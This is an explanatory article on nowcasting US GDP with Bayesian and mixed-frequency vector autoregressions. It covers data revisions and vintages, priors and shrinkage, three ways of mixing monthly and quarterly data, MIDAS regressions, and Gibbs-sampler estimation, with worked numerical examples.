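# Nowcasting with Bayesian and mixed-frequency vector autoregressions: how the prior and data revisions affect the estimates

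## What a nowcast is and why a Bayesian VAR needs a prior

Nowcasting means estimating the current or very recent value of an economic series before the official figure is available. The usual target is growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces, because statistical agencies compile it once a quarter and publish it weeks after the quarter ends. In the meantime, they publish monthly figures on unemployment, prices, factory output and consumer spending, and a nowcast is an estimate of GDP growth based on those figures.

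One standard tool for nowcasting is the vector autoregression (VAR), a set of linear equations in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. A Bayesian VAR (BVAR) estimates the coefficients by combining the data with a prior distribution, which specifies in advance which coefficient values the forecaster considers plausible and how firmly. The nowcast therefore depends on the prior as well as the data, and statistical agencies keep revising the data after publication.

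### One quarter, month by month

The table uses the third quarter of 2026 in the United States, July to September, as an example. It shows the latest period available for each of eleven series, eight monthly and three quarterly, at the end of four successive months. Schorfheide and Song (2013) used these series for their model in *Real-Time Forecasting with a Mixed-Frequency VAR*. The table adapts to 2026 the pattern of data availability that Schorfheide and Song (2021) laid out for the spring quarter in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*.

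| Series | 31 July | 31 August | 30 September | 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, hours worked, consumer prices, industrial production, consumer spending | June | July | August | September |
| Federal funds rate, Treasury bond yield, S&P 500 share index | July | August | September | October |
| GDP, fixed investment, government expenditure | Q2 | Q2 | Q2 | Q3 |

When the third quarter ends on 30 September, a forecaster has two months of data for most monthly series, all three months for interest rates and share prices, and no GDP figure for the quarter. Econometricians call this uneven end of the data set the ragged edge.

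The figures in each column come out on different dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) scheduled the July employment report for 7 August, August's for 4 September and September's for 2 October (*CES News Release Dates*, 2026). Industrial production figures come out around the middle of the following month. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, scheduled August's consumer spending for 30 September (*Release Schedule*), only just in time for its column. The first official estimate of third-quarter GDP, the "advance" estimate, came out on 29 October and showed growth of 3.4 percent at an annual rate. All GDP growth rates below are also at annual rates.

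Release schedules are sometimes disrupted, so a nowcasting model has to cope with gaps in the middle of the data as well as at the end. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, BLS collected no household data for October, leaving a gap in the unemployment series. BEA (2025) explained that its first report on GDP for the third quarter of that year replaced both the advance estimate due on 30 October and the second estimate due on 26 November.

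### Figures that change after publication

A revision is a change an agency makes to a figure it has already published. GDP is revised many times. After the advance estimate, BEA publishes a second and a third estimate about a month apart, then annual updates and, less often, comprehensive updates that can also change definitions and methods. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent on 25 November, with the third estimate due on 23 December. Estimated growth for the first quarter of 2026 was 1.6 percent in May, 2.1 percent in June and 2.5 percent by the end of September.

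So the answer to a question like "how fast did GDP grow in early 2026?" depends on which date's version of the data is used. The data set as it stood on a given date is called a vintage, and a fair test of a nowcast has to use the vintage that was available to the forecaster at the time.

The upward revision of 0.9 percentage points in November was large but not extraordinary. BEA (2023) put the average revision, ignoring sign, at 0.5 percentage points from the advance to the second estimate, 0.6 from the advance to the third, and 1.2 from the advance to the latest estimate. BEA (2021) calculated that 90 percent of revisions from the advance to the second estimate should fall between −0.94 and +1.14 points, which puts the November revision within the range but near the top.

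Monthly series are revised too. For its first estimate of a month's industrial production, the Federal Reserve has about 78 percent of the source data, weighted by value added, and estimates the rest. The share rises to 98 percent by the fifth month, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). The resulting revisions are mostly small. Revisions to payroll employment can be much larger. On 11 February 2026, BLS cut its seasonally adjusted count of jobs for March 2025 by 898,000 and its unadjusted count by 862,000, or 0.5 percent, according to its *The Employment Situation* (2026).

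The revision came from a routine step that BLS calls benchmarking. BLS estimates employment each month from a sample of employers, and once a year it re-anchors the estimate to near-complete counts from unemployment-insurance tax records. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) gives the average size of the adjustment over the previous ten years as 0.2 percent, so this one was more than twice the average. The adjustment also changes the estimates for months before and after March. BLS assumes that the error built up at a steady rate since the last benchmark and spreads the correction over those months in a straight line, a procedure that BLS (2025) described for the year before. It then carries the corrected level forward. Together with new seasonal factors and other updates, the benchmark reduced estimated job growth over 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 and changed January 2025 from a gain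 of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000. Anyone who put the original January figure into a model during 2025 was therefore using data with the wrong sign.

The next benchmark correction looks much smaller. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts it at −79,000 for March 2026, with the final figure due in February 2027.

### Scoring a nowcast

Revisions make it hard to say how wrong a nowcast was. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes a running model-based estimate of GDP growth called GDPNow. On 26 August it stood at 4.6 percent for the third quarter, according to the copy in InsuranceNewsNet's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent Wed, 26 Aug 2026* (2026). That was 1.2 percentage points above the advance estimate but only 0.3 points above the second estimate. An error of 0.3 points is very good for a nowcast made with a month of the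 quarter left. Forecasters disagree about which estimate should count as the outcome. Schorfheide and Song used the latest vintage they had, from January 2012, reasoning that it is presumably closer to the truth.

Once the outcome is settled, two measures do most of the work. The root mean squared error (RMSE) takes each forecast error, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root:

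RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)² ]

Errors of 1 and −2 points give an RMSE of √2.5, or about 1.6. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small ones. Researchers often report the RMSE relative to a rival model's. Schorfheide and Song, for instance, compared their model with a quarterly VAR, in which every series is averaged to quarterly frequency. The RMSE of their GDP growth nowcasts was 15 percent lower than the quarterly VAR's at the end of a quarter's first month and 27 percent lower at the end of its third month.

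RMSE looks only at the single number forecast. A BVAR produces a whole probability distribution, and the log score grades that: it is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, and higher is better. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an outcome y,

log score = −½ ln(2π) − ln σ − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose growth turns out at 4.3 percent and the forecast centres on 3.5. The log score is −1.24 with a standard deviation of 1, −2.00 with 0.4, and −2.05 with 3. The RMSE is the same in all three cases, but the log score penalises both the overconfidence of the 0.4 forecast and the vagueness of the 3 forecast.

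### A VAR and its coefficients

The smallest interesting VAR has two variables and one lag. Let y(t) be the logarithm of industrial production in month t and r(t) the unemployment rate. Then

y(t) = c₁ + a₁₁ y(t−1) + a₁₂ r(t−1) + u₁(t)

r(t) = c₂ + a₂₁ y(t−1) + a₂₂ r(t−1) + u₂(t)

The c's are constants, and the a's are the lag coefficients. For example, a₁₂ is the effect of last month's unemployment on this month's production. The u's are shocks, the part of each variable that past values do not predict, and they may be correlated with each other. To forecast next month, the forecaster puts this month's values on the right-hand side and sets the shocks to zero. To forecast the month after, the forecaster replaces this month's values with the forecasts for next month.

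With n variables and p lags the same thing in matrix form is

x(t) = c + Φ₁ x(t−1) + … + Φₚ x(t−p) + u(t),  u(t) ~ N(0, Σ)

where x(t) lists the n variables, each Φ is an n × n table of coefficients, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the shocks. Every equation now has n × p lag coefficients. For the two-variable example that is 2. For the monthly model of Schorfheide and Song, with 11 variables and 6 lags, it is 66, and the eleven equations together have 726. (Their quarterly VAR uses 2 lags, so 22 per equation.) Three of the eleven variables are quarterly, which means that 18 of the 66 coefficients belong to monthly values that nobody ever observes directly.

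Their first estimation sample has little data for estimating this many coefficients. It runs from January 1968 to July 1997, which is 355 months, or a little over five for each coefficient in an equation.

Ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit such an equation, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors in the sample. Adding a regressor therefore never worsens the fit in the sample, even if the regressor is irrelevant. If all 66 lags were irrelevant and the shocks were independent and normal, the fitted equation would still account for about 66/354 of the variable's variance in the sample, or roughly 19 percent, by chance. None of that fit would carry over to new data, where the equation's forecasts would have a mean squared error about a fifth higher than forecasts that ignored the lags and used the historical average.

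Lags in real macroeconomic data are relevant, but they closely resemble each other. The price level in May, for example, is nearly the same as in April. Least squares can therefore hardly separate their effects, and it may estimate a large positive coefficient for one and a large negative coefficient for the other. The two effects nearly cancel in the sample but stop cancelling when the economy behaves in a new way.

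Dropping variables and lags would reduce the noise, but it would also discard any useful information they contain. A prior lets the forecaster keep them all while shrinking most of their coefficients toward zero.

### Shrinkage with one coefficient

Consider a single coefficient, say a₁₂. Before looking at the data the forecaster holds a prior: a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The data give an estimate with standard error s. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of the coefficient given both sources, and its mean is a weighted average:

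posterior mean = w × data estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean,  where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It rises as the data become more informative, which lowers s, and falls when the forecaster tightens the prior by choosing a smaller τ. Pulling estimates toward values set in advance is called shrinkage.

Suppose the prior mean is 0 (last month's unemployment has no effect on production) with a standard deviation of 0.1, and least squares returns 0.40 with a standard error of 0.2. Then w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2 and the posterior mean is 0.08, so most of the apparent effect has gone. Four times as much data would halve the standard error. If the estimate stayed at 0.40, the weight would rise to 0.5 and the posterior mean to 0.20. With sixteen times the data, the weight would be 0.8 and the posterior mean 0.32. The prior would hardly matter in a long enough sample, but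 macroeconomic samples are too short for that.

Shrinkage deliberately biases an estimate, but it can still make the estimate more accurate by reducing sampling noise. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. In the first example, the least-squares estimate has no bias and a variance of 0.04. The shrunken estimate has a variance of w² × 0.04 = 0.0016 and a squared bias of (0.8 × the true coefficient)². If the true coefficient is 0.1, the shrunken estimate's expected squared error is 0.008, a fifth of the least-squares figure. If the true coefficient is 0.4, the error is about 0.10, roughly two and a half times the least-squares figure. The two estimates have equal expected squared error when the true coefficient is roughly 0.25 or −0.25.

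That calculation illustrates the main benefit and the main risk of a prior. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate when the truth is reasonably near the value the forecaster shrinks toward, and less accurate when it is far away. With hundreds of coefficients, the forecaster can be wrong about some and still gain accuracy overall. The forecaster must also decide how far to shrink. With no shrinkage the BVAR goes back to fitting noise, and with unlimited shrinkage the data have no effect on the estimates, which simply match the prior. Schorfheide and Song found that their model's performance was sensitive to this choice, and they expected an intermediate amount of shrinkage to give the best forecasts.

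### How the method developed

Christopher Sims brought VARs into macroeconomics with *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), in which he argued that the large structural models of the day relied on restrictions nobody had good reason to believe. Dropping those restrictions left many coefficients to estimate. To deal with this, Robert Litterman proposed a prior in 1980 centred on each variable following a random walk, in which the best forecast of next month's value is this month's. Doan, Litterman and Sims (1984) extended his work. The prior is called the Minnesota prior because Litterman and Sims worked at the University of Minnesota and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Most Bayesian VARs stayed small for a long time. Then Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) estimated one with 131 monthly series and showed that it could forecast well, provided the prior became tighter as the number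 of variables grew. Schorfheide and Song used a version of the same prior for their eleven series, in a monthly model that includes quarterly GDP.

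## Putting monthly and quarterly series in one model

A VAR needs a value for every variable in every period, but GDP is quarterly and industrial production is monthly. The simplest remedy is to average the monthly figures and estimate a quarterly VAR, but this delays the use of new data. On 30 September 2026, September's figure for industrial production was still missing, so there was no third-quarter average and a quarterly VAR could not use the July and August figures. Averaging also discards information about the order of events within a quarter. A one-month jump in production gives the same quarterly average whether it comes in July or September, although a jump in September is better evidence about October.

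Economists have kept the monthly detail in three ways. The state-space form is a monthly VAR in which monthly GDP is a hidden variable. The stacked form is a quarterly VAR in which July, August and September production are three separate variables. The cube-root form starts from an ordinary quarterly VAR and works out the monthly model that would produce it. In *Nowcasting with large Bayesian vector autoregressions*, Cimadomo, Giannone and colleagues (2020) built all three from the same 18 US series, 4 quarterly and 14 monthly.

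### State-space form: monthly GDP as a hidden variable

Schorfheide and Song assume the economy follows a monthly VAR. Their vector x(t) combines xₘ(t), the eight monthly series, with x_q(t), the unobserved monthly values of the three quarterly series.

A state-space model consists of two equations. The transition equation describes how the variables evolve. To write a VAR with six lags as an equation with only one, Schorfheide and Song put six months of all the variables into a single long vector, the state:

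z(t) = [x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−5)]

z(t) = F₁ z(t−1) + F_c + v(t)

The top eleven rows of F₁ contain the VAR coefficients. The remaining rows only move each value one place down the list, so that this month's GDP becomes last month's GDP when the next month begins. The first eleven entries of v(t) are the VAR's shocks, and the rest are zero.

The measurement equation connects the state to the published figures. For the monthly series the connection is trivial, and for the quarterly series it is an average:

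yₘ(t) = xₘ(t)

y_q(t) = ⅓ [x_q(t) + x_q(t−1) + x_q(t−2)],  in March, June, September and December only

The two lines combine into

y(t) = M(t) Λ z(t)

where Λ computes the averages and M(t) selects the rows for which a figure exists. M(t) is what lets the model cope with the ragged edge. On 30 September 2026, the selection for August kept all eight monthly series, and the selection for September kept only the federal funds rate, the bond yield and the share index. The missing unemployment rate for October 2025 simply removes one row for that month.

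The quarterly figure is the average of the monthly figures, rather than their sum, because US national accounts report flows at annual rates. If the economy produces at an annual rate of $30.0 trillion in July, $30.3 trillion in August and $30.6 trillion in September, GDP for the quarter is $30.3 trillion.

A quarterly average fixes only the sum of the three monthly values. If an index of GDP averages 101 over a quarter, the monthly values could have been 100, 101 and 102, or 101.5, 101.5 and 100. Under the VAR, some of these paths are more likely than others. If GDP usually moves with industrial production, and production fell in the third month, the second path is more likely. Forecasters therefore estimate the unobserved monthly values together with the VAR's coefficients, by simulation. The first sample in Schorfheide and Song has 118 quarterly GDP figures, so 354 monthly values have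 to be estimated.

The averaging is slightly approximate because GDP enters the model in logarithms. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, whereas the published figure is an arithmetic mean of dollar amounts. The difference is negligible in normal times, at roughly a ten-thousandth of a percent with steady growth of 0.2 percent a month, but it grows when output moves sharply. For monthly levels of 100, 90 and 95, the arithmetic mean is 95.00 and the geometric mean is 94.91, a gap of about 0.09 percent, which would distort quarterly growth by almost 0.4 percentage points at an annual rate.

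Because the relationship is only approximate, some forecasters include a small error in it. Chan, Poon and Zhu (2021), in *Efficient Estimation of State-Space Mixed-Frequency VARs*, show how to impose the average either exactly or with such an error, and prefer the second because it is much faster to compute in large models. *High-Dimensional Conditionally Gaussian State Space Models with Missing Data* (2023) also includes an error, in a weekly model, and sets its variance at 10⁻⁸. Weekly models need more complicated averages because the number of weeks in a month or quarter varies.

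State-space form is attractive mainly because it produces an estimate of monthly GDP, which has uses beyond nowcasting. *Monthly GDP Growth Estimates for the U.S. States* (Koop, McIntyre and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixed-frequency VAR to estimate past monthly growth in individual states. Economists who study monetary policy at monthly frequency often use industrial production as a stand-in for GDP, but Chan and colleagues found that it may be a poor one. Their median estimate of the response to the same change in monetary policy fell to −0.5 percent for industrial production but never went below −0.2 percent for GDP.

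The main drawback is computing time, because the simulation has to draw every hidden value repeatedly. Schorfheide and Song reduce the work by leaving the observed monthly series out of the state wherever the data are complete, which cuts the state from 66 entries to 21. They need the full state only for the last few months, where monthly figures are missing too. Chan and colleagues developed faster methods because they describe the computing burden of standard ones as prohibitive for very large VARs.

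### Levels or growth rates

The three-month average above applies to the logarithm of the level of GDP. Many forecasters prefer to model growth rates, and the averaging rule then changes. Let g(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) be monthly growth in log GDP, and let t be the last month of a quarter. Growth in the quarterly average is

⅓ [x(t) + x(t−1) + x(t−2)] − ⅓ [x(t−3) + x(t−4) + x(t−5)]

Pair each month with the month three places earlier. The difference x(t) − x(t−3) is the sum of three monthly growth rates, g(t) + g(t−1) + g(t−2), and the other two pairs work the same way. Collecting terms gives

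quarterly growth = ⅓ g(t) + ⅔ g(t−1) + g(t−2) + ⅔ g(t−3) + ⅓ g(t−4)

Roberto Mariano and Yasutomo Murasawa introduced this rule to mixed-frequency modelling in 2003, and it is still commonly used. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) uses it to estimate monthly GDP growth, and *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) uses it in a mixed-frequency VAR.

For the third quarter, the weights are ⅓ on growth in September, ⅔ on August, 1 on July, ⅔ on June and ⅓ on May. Suppose GDP jumps by 0.9 percent in a single month and stays at its new level. If the jump comes in July, all of it goes into third-quarter growth. If it comes in September, only 0.3 points go into the third quarter and the other 0.6 go into the fourth. At annual rates, the July jump adds about 3.6 points to third-quarter growth and the September jump adds about 1.2. Third-quarter growth also depends on growth in May and June, so a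 forecaster knows part of it before the quarter begins.

Schorfheide and Song, like Cimadomo and colleagues, use log levels for series such as GDP and prices, and plain levels for interest rates and unemployment. The argument for levels is that they preserve long-run relationships. For example, consumer spending might rise over several years to 2 percent above its usual ratio to GDP. A VAR in levels can forecast a correction however slowly the gap opened, but a VAR in growth rates with a few lags cannot, because its equations no longer include the growth that opened the gap.

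The argument for using growth rates is that small coefficient errors in a levels VAR can produce implausible trends. Cimadomo and colleagues add an extra prior to limit this problem. McCracken, Owyang and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Real-Time Forecasting and Scenario Analysis using a Large Mixed-Frequency Bayesian VAR*, avoid it by converting trending series into growth rates or changes before estimation. The long-run relationships probably matter less for a nowcast, which extends only a quarter ahead, than for a forecast two years ahead. The choice between levels and growth rates still affects the prior, because last month's value is a sensible first guess for the level of GDP but usually a poor one for its monthly growth rate.

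### Stacked form: each month as its own variable

Stacked form has no hidden variables. Ghysels (2016), in *Macroeconomics and the reality of mixed frequency data*, set it out for macroeconomics, although engineers had used similar models earlier. With quarterly GDP and monthly industrial production, the vector for the third quarter is

Y(t) = [July production, August production, September production, third-quarter GDP]

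and the model is a quarterly VAR in this vector:

Y(t) = C + B₁ Y(t−1) + … + Bₚ Y(t−p) + ε(t),  ε(t) ~ N(0, Σ)

With one lag, the GDP equation is

GDP(Q3) = c + b₁ × April production + b₂ × May production + b₃ × June production + b₄ × GDP(Q2) + ε

Q quarterly series and M monthly series make N = Q + 3M variables. McCracken and colleagues use one quarterly series and twelve monthly ones, so N = 1 + 3 × 12 = 37. Their model has a single lag, so each equation has 37 lag coefficients and the whole model has 1,369.

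July and August production affect the nowcast of third-quarter GDP through Σ, which contains the covariances between the shocks, because they do not appear on the right-hand side of the GDP equation. When July production comes in, the forecaster takes its difference from the model's forecast and multiplies it by the covariance of the July and GDP shocks divided by the variance of the July shock. Suppose the series are growth rates in percent, the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.3. If production growth is 2 points higher than forecast, the nowcast of GDP growth rises by 0.6 points. If every such covariance were zero, no monthly figure for a quarter would change the nowcast of GDP for that quarter. Hecq, Ternes and Wilms (2022), in *Hierarchical Regularizers for Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregressions*, use this to find useful indicators. They estimate Σ with a method that sets weak covariances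 to exactly zero, then look at which months of which series still have a nonzero covariance with GDP.

The blocks also create an odd lag structure. McCracken and colleagues put May, June and July in one block. In their model, July's value depends directly on the values for February, March and April, but on those for May and June only through the correlation of the shocks.

Stacked form is more flexible than state-space form because each month of the quarter has its own coefficients, so the relationship between production and GDP can differ between July and September. If it doesn't differ, the extra coefficients are unnecessary. Suppose that production, measured as a deviation from its average, is 0.9 times last month's value plus a shock. A monthly model can describe this with one coefficient, but a stacked VAR with one lag has nine, which link the three months of one quarter to the three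 months of the previous one. The correct values are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the effect of June on July, August and September, and zero for the effects of April and May. Unless the prior supplies this pattern, it has to be estimated from the data. According to EViews' *Technical Background*, a manual for econometric software, Ghysels's prior assumes a monthly process of this kind, so the prior means are powers of a monthly coefficient.

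A stacked VAR is as simple to estimate as any quarterly VAR, and it uses GDP exactly as published, with no approximation for its monthly values. However, it does not produce a monthly GDP series. Gaps in the middle of the data are also harder to handle. With five lags, the missing unemployment rate for October 2025 affects the row for the fourth quarter of 2025 and, as a lagged value, the rows for the next five quarters, so the forecaster has to fill in the figure or drop those quarters. A weekly series would add about thirteen variables, so McCracken and colleagues use a four-week average of unemployment claims instead of the weekly figures.

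### Cube-root form: a monthly model from a quarterly one

Giannone, Monti and Reichlin (2014), in *Exploiting the monthly data flow in structural forecasting*, wanted to use monthly data in the quarterly models that central banks already had. They worked with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive their equations from economic theory. Cimadomo and colleagues later applied their method to a BVAR.

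The method first redefines each variable as a running three-month average. In September, the running average covers July to September and equals the ordinary quarterly figure. In August, it covers June to August. The quarterly VAR, written with one lag in the same way as the state-space model above, then relates values three months apart:

Y(t) = Φ Y(t−3) + ν(t)

where t now counts months and the equation holds at the end of each quarter. The method assumes that a monthly equation of the same type lies behind it:

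Y(t) = Φₘ Y(t−1) + νₘ(t)

Applying the monthly equation three times gives

Y(t) = Φₘ³ Y(t−3) + νₘ(t) + Φₘ νₘ(t−1) + Φₘ² νₘ(t−2)

so Φₘ³ must equal Φ. The monthly matrix is a cube root of the quarterly one.

For a single variable, the monthly coefficient is the cube root of the quarterly one, so a quarterly coefficient of 0.729 implies a monthly coefficient of 0.9. The variance of the quarterly shock is then 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴, or about 2.47, times the variance of the monthly shock, so the standard deviation of the monthly shock is about 0.64 times that of the quarterly shock.

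Suppose the unemployment rate averaged 1 percentage point above normal in the second quarter. The quarterly model forecasts 0.729 points above normal for the third quarter. The monthly model gives the same forecast, but it also forecasts a running average of 0.9 for July and 0.81 for August. If the running average for July turns out to be 1.1 instead of 0.9, the monthly model's forecast for the quarter rises to 1.1 × 0.81, or about 0.89. The quarterly model cannot use the July figure, so its forecast stays at 0.729.

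With several variables, the forecaster takes the cube root of each eigenvalue of Φ. The eigenvalues are the factors by which certain combinations of the variables grow or shrink each quarter. A real eigenvalue has one real cube root, but a complex pair of eigenvalues, which represents a cycle, has three possible roots.

Three different monthly cycles can look like the same 12-quarter cycle in data recorded once a quarter. The first turns 10 degrees a month, or 30 degrees a quarter, and repeats every 36 months. The second turns 130 degrees a month and repeats about every 2.8 months. After three months it has turned 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, so it is in the same position as the first. The third turns 110 degrees a month in the opposite direction, repeats about every 3.3 months, and also reaches that position after three months.

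With k pairs of complex eigenvalues, there are 3ᵏ candidate monthly models. The quarterly VAR of Cimadomo and colleagues has 18 variables and 5 lags, so it has 90 eigenvalues. If all were complex, there would be 3⁴⁵ candidates, or about 3 × 10²¹. Giannone and colleagues simply take the root with the smallest angle for each pair, which gives the slowest cycle. This is reasonable for seasonally adjusted data, where a genuine three-month cycle would be unexpected. They got the same model when they instead chose the root that made the observed monthly data most probable.

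Some matrices have no cube root. For example, the matrix of a one-variable model with three lags has none if only the first lag has a nonzero coefficient. Giannone and colleagues warn about this mainly for DSGE models, where redundant variables can create the problem. It is less of a concern for a BVAR because estimated VAR coefficients are almost never exactly zero.

The more serious limitations are in what the monthly model can represent. When the quarterly VAR has several lags, each variable in the monthly model depends on the running averages one month ago, four months ago, seven months ago and so on. Together these averages cover every past month, but the three months in each average always have equal weight. For flows such as GDP, successive running averages also share two of their three months, so their shocks overlap, whereas the monthly equation treats each month's shock as new.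 Giannone and colleagues accept this error because Doz, Giannone and Reichlin had found its effect to be small. Variables measured at a single point in time don't have overlapping shocks.

### The same 18 series in each form

The versions built by Cimadomo and colleagues differ greatly in size:

| Form | Variables | Lags | Lag coefficients per equation | Lag coefficients in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
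| State-space | 18 | 17 months | 306 | 5,508 |
| Stacked | 4 + 3 × 14 = 46 | 5 quarters | 230 | 10,580 |
| Cube-root | 18 | 5 quarters | 90 | 1,620 |

The lags cover the same span of time, although their numbers differ. The first month of the quarter five quarters earlier is 17 months before the last month of the current quarter.

Their data begin in October 1986 and the test ends with the first quarter of 2018. After allowing for lags, this leaves at most 121 quarters or 361 months. The stacked VAR has nearly twice as many coefficients in each equation as observations, so least squares could not give a unique answer. The state-space model has slightly more months than coefficients, but its monthly GDP values are themselves estimates. Only the cube-root form has comfortably fewer coefficients than observations, and even its estimates of 90 coefficients from 121 quarters would be very noisy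 without a prior.

The stacked VAR also has the largest Σ, with 1,081 distinct variances and covariances, compared with 171 in each of the other two models. This matters because current-quarter data affect the stacked nowcast only through those covariances.

State-space and stacked models use monthly data both to estimate the coefficients and to update the nowcast. The cube-root form estimates its coefficients from quarterly data alone and uses monthly data only to update the nowcast. This discards information, but it suits an institution that trusts its quarterly model and does not want to re-estimate it. Cimadomo and colleagues found the three forms about equally accurate, so a forecaster can reasonably choose by purpose. The state-space form suits monthly GDP or data with many gaps, the stacked form suits easy estimation or month-specific effects, and the cube-root form suits extending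 an existing model.

### MIDAS regressions

A forecaster who wants only GDP does not need a VAR. Mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regression predicts a low-frequency variable directly from higher-frequency ones in a single equation. In the version that Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006) describe in *MIDAS Regressions*, with x₁ the latest monthly figure, x₂ the one before it and so on,

GDP growth = β₀ + β₁ (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K) + ε

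The weights add up to one and follow a formula with very few parameters. A common choice is

wₖ = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σⱼ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²)

With θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = −0.1 and six lags, the weights are 0.39, 0.29, 0.18, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. The forecaster estimates θ₁ and θ₂ from the data, and other values can make the weights fall faster, stay equal or rise before they fall. Like a prior, the formula prevents erratic coefficients when there are many lags. It is most valuable with daily data, because six months of trading days make 132 lags, far too many to estimate without restrictions.

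Monthly data need far fewer lags, so Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2011), in *U-MIDAS*, drop the formula and estimate each coefficient by least squares. They derive this regression from a monthly VAR but leave the regression's coefficients unrestricted, because one usually cannot recover the monthly coefficients exactly from quarterly data. McCracken and colleagues point out that a stacked VAR amounts to a system of such regressions, one for each variable.

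MIDAS has no equations for unemployment, prices or any other indicator, so a mistake in modelling them cannot spoil the GDP forecast. Without those equations, however, the forecaster needs a separate regression for each stage of the quarter and each forecast horizon. A VAR covers every stage and horizon with one set of coefficients. It also produces a joint forecast of all the variables, which a central bank needs if it wants to know what a particular path for interest rates would imply for GDP.

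## Estimating the model and updating the nowcast after each release

A mixed-frequency VAR in state-space form has two sets of unknowns, the coefficients and the hidden monthly values of GDP. If monthly GDP were known, the coefficients could be estimated by an ordinary regression with a prior, and if the coefficients were known, a standard algorithm would give the distribution of monthly GDP. The Gibbs sampler therefore draws monthly GDP from its distribution given the current coefficients, then draws new coefficients given that monthly GDP, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The early draws depend on the starting values, but the later ones come from the joint posterior of all the unknowns.

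### Drawing monthly GDP

Schorfheide and Song explain part of their method with a tiny case, one monthly and one quarterly series over three months. Let the monthly series be industrial production and the quarterly one GDP, both in percent above their June levels. The forecaster eventually has four figures:

xₘ(July), xₘ(August), xₘ(September) and ⅓ [x_q(July) + x_q(August) + x_q(September)]

Suppose the current coefficients make both series random walks. The monthly shocks to each series have a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two shocks is 0.5. Production rises by 2 percent in July and then stays level.

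For each month in order, the Kalman filter makes a forecast, compares it with the published figures and corrects its estimates. It forecasts no change in July production, so the whole rise of 2 is a forecast error, and the covariance of 0.5 raises the estimate of July GDP from 0 to 1. Production in August and September matches the forecast, so estimated GDP stays at 1. The variance of the estimate still rises, from 0.75 for July to 1.5 for August and 2.25 for September, because a new hidden shock affects GDP every month.

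Then the quarterly GDP figure comes out at 1.7, which is 0.7 above the estimate. The filter adds 0.45 to July, 0.75 to August and 0.90 to September, giving 1.45, 1.75 and 1.90, which average 1.7. September gets the largest correction because its estimate was the least certain.

In a longer sample, figures for later quarters also contain information about July. A second algorithm, the smoother, therefore runs backward from the last month and revises the earlier estimates.

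The Gibbs sampler uses a random draw of monthly GDP rather than the best estimate. One draw for three months might be 1.2, 1.9 and 2.0, and another 1.9, 1.6 and 1.6, both averaging 1.7. Using the best estimate every time would treat monthly GDP as known and make the nowcast look more certain than it is. A simulation smoother makes these draws. Cimadomo and colleagues use one by Durbin and Koopman, which first generates an artificial data set from the model, including its hidden values. It then smooths the difference between the real and artificial data and adds the artificial hidden values back. The resulting draws have the right average and the right amount of random variation.

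### Drawing the coefficients and simulating the nowcast

Once the sampler has drawn monthly GDP, the model is an ordinary monthly VAR with no gaps in the data. With the kind of prior that Schorfheide and Song use, the posterior then has a known form, so the sampler can draw directly from it, first the shock covariances Σ and then the coefficients given Σ. In the earlier one-coefficient example, the posterior has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.09, so one round might draw 0.15 and the next −0.02.

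To start the sampler, Cimadomo and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the quarterly figures and set the coefficients to their prior means. They also add a step to each round to draw the hyperparameters, the numbers that set the strength of the prior. Schorfheide and Song fix them beforehand. They run 20,000 rounds and discard the first 10,000.

Each of the remaining 10,000 draws produces one possible growth rate for the quarter. On 31 August, for example, a draw contains a set of coefficients and values for July and August GDP. The computer applies the coefficients to forecast September, adds a random shock, averages the three months and calculates growth from the second quarter. The 10,000 growth rates form the predictive distribution, and their mean or median is the nowcast. Their spread reflects uncertainty about the coefficients, past monthly GDP and future shocks. Schorfheide and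 Song continue each simulation for 24 months to get longer forecasts.

### Figures that are missing

When a figure is missing, the filter leaves its forecast for that month uncorrected, so it needs no special rule for missing data. The smoother can then improve the estimate using later data. Suppose the unemployment rate follows a random walk and stands at 4.0 percent in September and 4.4 percent in November, with no figure for October. The filter's estimate for October is 4.0 percent. The smoother raises it to 4.2 percent and halves its variance. Other series published for October can shift the estimate further.

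The 2025 government shutdown left a permanent gap of this kind in the unemployment series. The shutdown began on 1 October and lasted into November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. BLS could still collect October payroll data from firms afterwards, but it could not survey households retroactively (Fortune, 2025).

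The consumer price index for October 2025 is also missing, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect that month's survey prices retroactively. The Bureau announced that it would publish neither the all-items index nor the index excluding food and energy, and expected to publish only a few component indexes based on other sources. Two of the eight monthly series in Schorfheide and Song's model, unemployment and consumer prices, therefore have no figure for October. Hours worked do have one, because they come from the payroll survey.

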